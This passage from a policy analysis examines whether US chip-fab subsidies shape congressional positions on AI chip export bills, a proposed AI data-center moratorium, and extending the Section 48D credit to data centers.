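| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months and let Congress block other licenses | Banks (Indiana), Warren, Cotton, Jeanne Shaheen (New Hampshire), Pete Ricketts, Catherine Cortez Masto | 42–2 in favor |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on advanced AI chips abroad to catch smuggling | Cotton | 42–0 in favor |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs | Ricketts, Schumer (New York), Jim Risch (Idaho), Andy Kim | Approved |

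The table names a state only if it had a CHIPS award by July 2025. Indiana, New York and Idaho together have about 24% of the award money. No senator from Arizona or Texas, which together have 61%, helped introduce the GAIN AI, AI OVERWATCH or MATCH acts. That is only weak evidence of reluctance, since most senators from other states did not introduce them either. No one on the House committee, from a fab state or elsewhere, voted against the Chip Security Act. Its lead sponsor was Bill Huizenga of Michigan, which also has an award. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* lists another Michigan Republican, John Moolenaar, among the original cosponsors.

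Banks is the most striking name on the list because SK Hynix's project in West Lafayette, Indiana, depends on AI sales more than any other large project with a CHIPS award. If local plants made senators protective of AI chip sales, he should have been among the first to show it. In June 2026 he and Kim also asked the administration for tougher rules on contract manufacturers such as TSMC, to stop Chinese firms from getting AI chips through subsidiaries in other countries, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026). But neither Indiana nor New Jersey, Kim's state, has a TSMC fab.

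Risch's sponsorship of the MATCH Act is easier to explain by local interest. The act limits sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs, and Chinese memory makers compete with Idaho's Micron. Most of the direct cost would fall on equipment makers such as ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

The chip industry opposed the Chip Security Act even though it does not ban any sale. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Neuffer objected to mandatory, untested tracking features and warned that they could reduce foreign trust in American chips.

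By July 2026 all three bills were in a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill, a sign of support from senior senators, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Sen. Jim Banks. The defense bill then stalled because Democrats objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. In September, trade associations asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led the effort.

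A national security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, further increased support for the bills in November. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that enough Republicans were interested to make a veto-proof majority possible. On December 3, Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defense bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

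Congress had still not passed the final bill as of December 4. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. That is one advocate's guess, but the bills are much closer to becoming law than the GAIN AI Act was a year earlier. Companies had announced more American fabs in the meantime. If local fabs determined how Congress treats chip exports, the bills' prospects should have gotten worse.

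### Why export bans are a weak test

An export ban takes away a fab's Chinese orders, but during a shortage other buyers are waiting for the same chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that TSMC has had more willing buyers than it could supply since 2022, so every chip Nvidia might have sold to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere.

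Allen's argument implies that other buyers would take up all the capacity freed by lost Chinese orders, however many disappear. The share they take up is a in the formula for a plant's lost output, s × f × (1 − a), so a equals 1 and the loss is zero.

A limit on domestic AI computing would affect a fab differently from an export ban. Suppose a fab can make 100 units a month and has orders for 120, ten of them for China. An export ban would leave 110 orders, so the fab would stay full. A domestic cap that removed 30 orders would leave 90, so ten units of capacity would go unused. Replacement buyers would also be harder to find under a cap, because the fab would need phone or computer makers, who want different chips, while after an export ban American data centers can buy the same processors Chinese ones would have bought.

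The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act justified it by citing the shortage, and their text in the Congressional Record (2025) described demand for advanced AI chips as far greater than supply. Warren welcomed the measure's passage in the Senate, saying that American customers should not have to wait in line behind China's technology giants (Senate Banking Committee, *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*). Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of AI chips, reportedly supported the bill for the same reason (*White House Urges Congress to Reject GAIN AI Export Curbs*, from the news aggregator Particle News). These supporters wanted to change who got the chips without reducing the number that fabs made.

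Nvidia denied that American customers faced a shortage. That is hard to believe for the newest chips, because TSMC's fabs are nearly full. Neuffer made a better objection: some of the chips the bill covered have few American buyers, so a is well below 1 for those chips. Faisal reported that Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in a recent quarter. American data centers would probably not want all of them. Neuffer also warned that foreign customers who came to see American suppliers as unreliable would go elsewhere, which could reduce orders years later, after the shortage has ended.

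Even so, the sales at stake in the newest bills are small. The H200, an older Nvidia processor that the administration began licensing for China in May 2026, brought in less than 1% of the company's data-center revenue in the second quarter, and Nvidia has since stopped selling it there. Blackwell, the more advanced generation that the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban, could not legally be sold in China anyway. Schumer and Banks have shown that they will overrule Nvidia and ignore a warning from the chip industry's trade association, but neither has had to accept an idle production line in his home state.

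Some politicians also support both subsidies and export limits. Chris Coons of Delaware sponsored a bill to open the Section 48D credit to more suppliers and led another that would write existing limits on chip sales to China into law for 30 months. Politicians who see both policies as ways to stay ahead of China commonly combine them, as the Dutch and Japanese governments did.

### Proposals to stop building data centers

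Congress does not seem to have voted on any bill to cap the country's total AI computing. The closest proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced in March 2026.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Its draft findings cite warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) explains that the bill would also stop the expansion of existing data centers. According to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026), it would restrict exports of AI computing hardware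 to countries without similar safeguards. The export restrictions matter a lot for fabs because they would limit many sales to foreign data centers that could otherwise take the chips.

The Associated Press judged Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders's AI data center moratorium bill unlikely to advance (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). The House version had nine Democratic cosponsors in June (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

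The midterm elections made the idea more respectable. Data centers were a major issue in the campaign, and Democrats won both chambers. On November 17, outside the Capitol, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the committee that schedules House votes, and Will Lawrence, a newly elected member from Michigan. A few days earlier, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had urged his fellow Republican senators to act on a moratorium before they lost their majority.

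Several of the politicians most critical of data centers are from states with CHIPS awards. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) is the source for most of the positions below.

| Politician | Chip projects in the state | Position on data centers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, Vermont | GlobalFoundries, Burlington | Introduced the national moratorium |
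| Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, New York | Micron, Clay; GlobalFoundries, Malta | Introduced the House version |
| Sen. Josh Hawley, Missouri | One award, $20 million | Called for a national moratorium |
| Sen. Raphael Warnock, Georgia | Absolics, $75 million | Supports a statewide moratorium |
| Sen. Jon Husted, Ohio | Intel, New Albany | Wants data centers to pay for their own power |
| Sen. Martin Heinrich, New Mexico | Intel | Blocked an energy-cost bill as too weak |

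We can learn little about the fab-subsidy coalition from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. Sanders was the only member of the Senate's Democratic caucus to vote against the CHIPS Act, and Ocasio-Cortez represents part of New York City, far from the fab sites in Clay and Malta. Hawley's and Warnock's states each have one small award.

Husted is a better case because he helped recruit Intel to Ohio when he was lieutenant governor. His Ratepayer Protection Act would make technology companies pay for the power plants and grid equipment that their data centers need. The bill is much milder than a moratorium, and President Trump, who wants more data centers, said he would sign it. But it would make AI computing somewhat more expensive. If it raised the total cost by 2%, and buyers cut their purchases by 0.8% for each 1% increase, demand for AI chips would fall by 1.6%. Husted was evidently willing to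 risk a drop of that size.

In September 2026, Heinrich blocked a House-passed bill on data-center energy costs, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. He objected that the bill did not do enough to protect households and proposed a different one.

No politician from a fab state appears to have publicly opposed the moratorium on the grounds that it would reduce a local fab's orders. Schumer, Risch and Banks have supported export limits, but that doesn't show how they would respond to a domestic halt. Fab-state politicians may not have bothered to fight the bill because it is unlikely to pass.

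Voters can also see the costs of data centers much more easily than the benefits to fabs. They get an electricity bill every month, but connecting a data center in Georgia with a memory plant in Idaho takes several steps. Residents near a fab may even prefer fewer data centers. Many people around Micron's site in Clay, New York, already worry about the power supply, and a new data center nearby would compete for the same electricity.

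The main trade associations, the Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, also seem to have taken no public position on the moratorium bill. Both were asking for subsidies. In a July 2026 letter about the memory shortage, SEMI (2026) asked the government to increase supply through trade agreements, remove regulations that slow new memory plants, and work with Congress to extend the Section 48D credit. AI companies' purchases had helped cause the shortage, but SEMI proposed to relieve it by building more capacity, which suits its members whether or not data centers keep growing.

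Olson's theory offers another explanation for the associations' silence. AI and cloud companies would lose far more from a moratorium than most chipmakers, so chipmakers can let them pay to fight it. The silence doesn't mean that chipmakers are indifferent. They spoke up about the GAIN AI Act, which was close to becoming law.

### When the chip credit began to look like a data-center subsidy

OpenAI tried to qualify for the chip tax credit in 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House on October 27 asking it to extend the 35% Section 48D credit to AI data centers, server makers, and suppliers of electrical grid parts. The extension would have required Congress to change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

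The cost could have been enormous. OpenAI planned to build $500 billion of data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). If all of that spending qualified, the credit on one company's projects would come to:

0.35 × $500 billion = $175 billion

That is about four and a half times the CHIPS Act's $39 billion incentives program. Some of the money would not have qualified, but other companies were also building data centers.

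Lehane also asked for grants and loans for suppliers of copper, aluminum, rare earths and the special steel used in transformers. A credit on those terms would have created a coalition much closer to the one the claim describes. Many districts without a fab have transformer or steel plants, and a company that sells equipment to data centers, unlike a maker of car chips, has an obvious reason to fight a halt to data center construction.

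The request came at a bad time because, soon after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could back data center financing, then withdrew the remark. White House officials indicated they were not considering loan guarantees for AI infrastructure. By late 2026 the credit still did not cover data centers.

Congress had meanwhile become more suspicious of tax breaks for data centers. Wu (2026) reported in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny* that in October 2026 a bipartisan group of House members was scrutinizing credits for Meta's data centers, as part of a wider response to voters' anger about AI construction. A year earlier, a company asking for the chip credit to cover data centers had mainly risked a refusal, but now the request could hurt the credit itself.

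Michel, who opposes the credit, argues that letting it expire is the easiest way to stop subsidizing data centers. This is clever politics because it gives people who dislike data centers a reason to oppose a subsidy that most of them have never heard of.

Letting the tax credit for fabs lapse would do little to slow data-center building in the next few years. The credit reduces the cost of building a fab, which helps data-center owners only if chips become cheaper or more plentiful as a result. During a shortage, chip prices depend mostly on what buyers will pay, so fab owners probably keep much of the benefit. Part of the credit goes to plants that mainly serve carmakers and industrial companies. Fabs already under construction would keep the credit after the deadline, and companies that decided against building a fab in Ohio or Texas might build one in Taiwan instead and supply the same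 data centers.

Michel's argument could still change how the coalition behaves. A senator who wants the credit extended now has a reason to present fabs in terms of national security and factory jobs, and to avoid the fight over data centers. In that case, defending the subsidy would make the senator less likely to defend demand for AI chips, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But AI and cloud groups did sign the industry's May 2026 letter supporting an extension, so the two sides still cooperate on the subsidy.

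### The companies and officials who would lead the opposition

A serious attempt to limit AI computing would face powerful opponents even if the United States had no subsidized fabs. However, these opponents disagree about exports, so their past lobbying is only a partial guide to how they would respond.

| Group | Position on export limits | Position on, or stake in, a limit at home |
|---|---|---|
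| Nvidia | Lobbied against the GAIN AI Act | Would lose sales directly |
| OpenAI, Google and others, through their trade group | Opposed the Chip Security Act | Could train and run fewer models |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act | Would have less computing to rent out |
| White House | Opposed the GAIN AI Act | Promotes data-center building |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Opposed the GAIN AI and Chip Security acts | No known position on the moratorium |
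| Security-minded members of Congress | Sponsored the limits | Divided or undeclared |

Nvidia has the most direct interest in these limits. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's department also controls the CHIPS awards. But access to the executive branch helps a company less once Congress has turned against it. At the December 3 hearing, Banks mocked Huang for now claiming to support a bill that Nvidia had fought.

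AI developers would probably fight a cap on computing harder than the export bills, since it would limit their own growth. Roll Call, citing Axios, described Anthropic as a notable exception to the industry's campaign against the export bills. That split may not carry over to a computing cap, because an AI company that supports limits on Chinese purchases might still oppose limits on its own.

Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could support the GAIN AI Act because it promised them more chips, but they would oppose a cap, which would give them fewer. Investors would have a similar interest, because they have lent large sums expecting data centers to fill up with paying customers. Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's report, also reported that the developer TeraWulf planned to sell $5 billion of bonds to build a single data center for Anthropic in Kentucky. A moratorium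 that exempted projects already under way would protect many of these lenders, but a cap on computing use might not.

Security arguments have pushed Congress toward export limits, but they would mostly weigh against a domestic cap. Semafor reported that American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation backed the three export bills in a letter that called American dominance in AI chips a security imperative. People who think this way want China to have fewer chips and the United States to have more. They would probably accept a cap only if China agreed to one and the United States could verify its compliance. Some conservative critics of China, such as Hawley, would not put the AI race first.

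Fab interests seem minor next to these groups, but they could offer access to politicians whom AI companies can't easily persuade. A Democrat from New York or Oregon who distrusts technology companies may still listen to a construction union or the mayor of a town with a fab. AI companies would have good reason to recruit these unions and mayors and to describe a cap on chip demand as a threat to factory jobs.

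In 2025, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, gave a similar warning about limits on chip sales to China. He failed to persuade Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, but many American buyers were waiting for any chips that didn't go to China. A domestic cap would restrict those buyers too, so the same warning would be more believable, especially if Micron said it would delay one of its fabs in Clay, New York.
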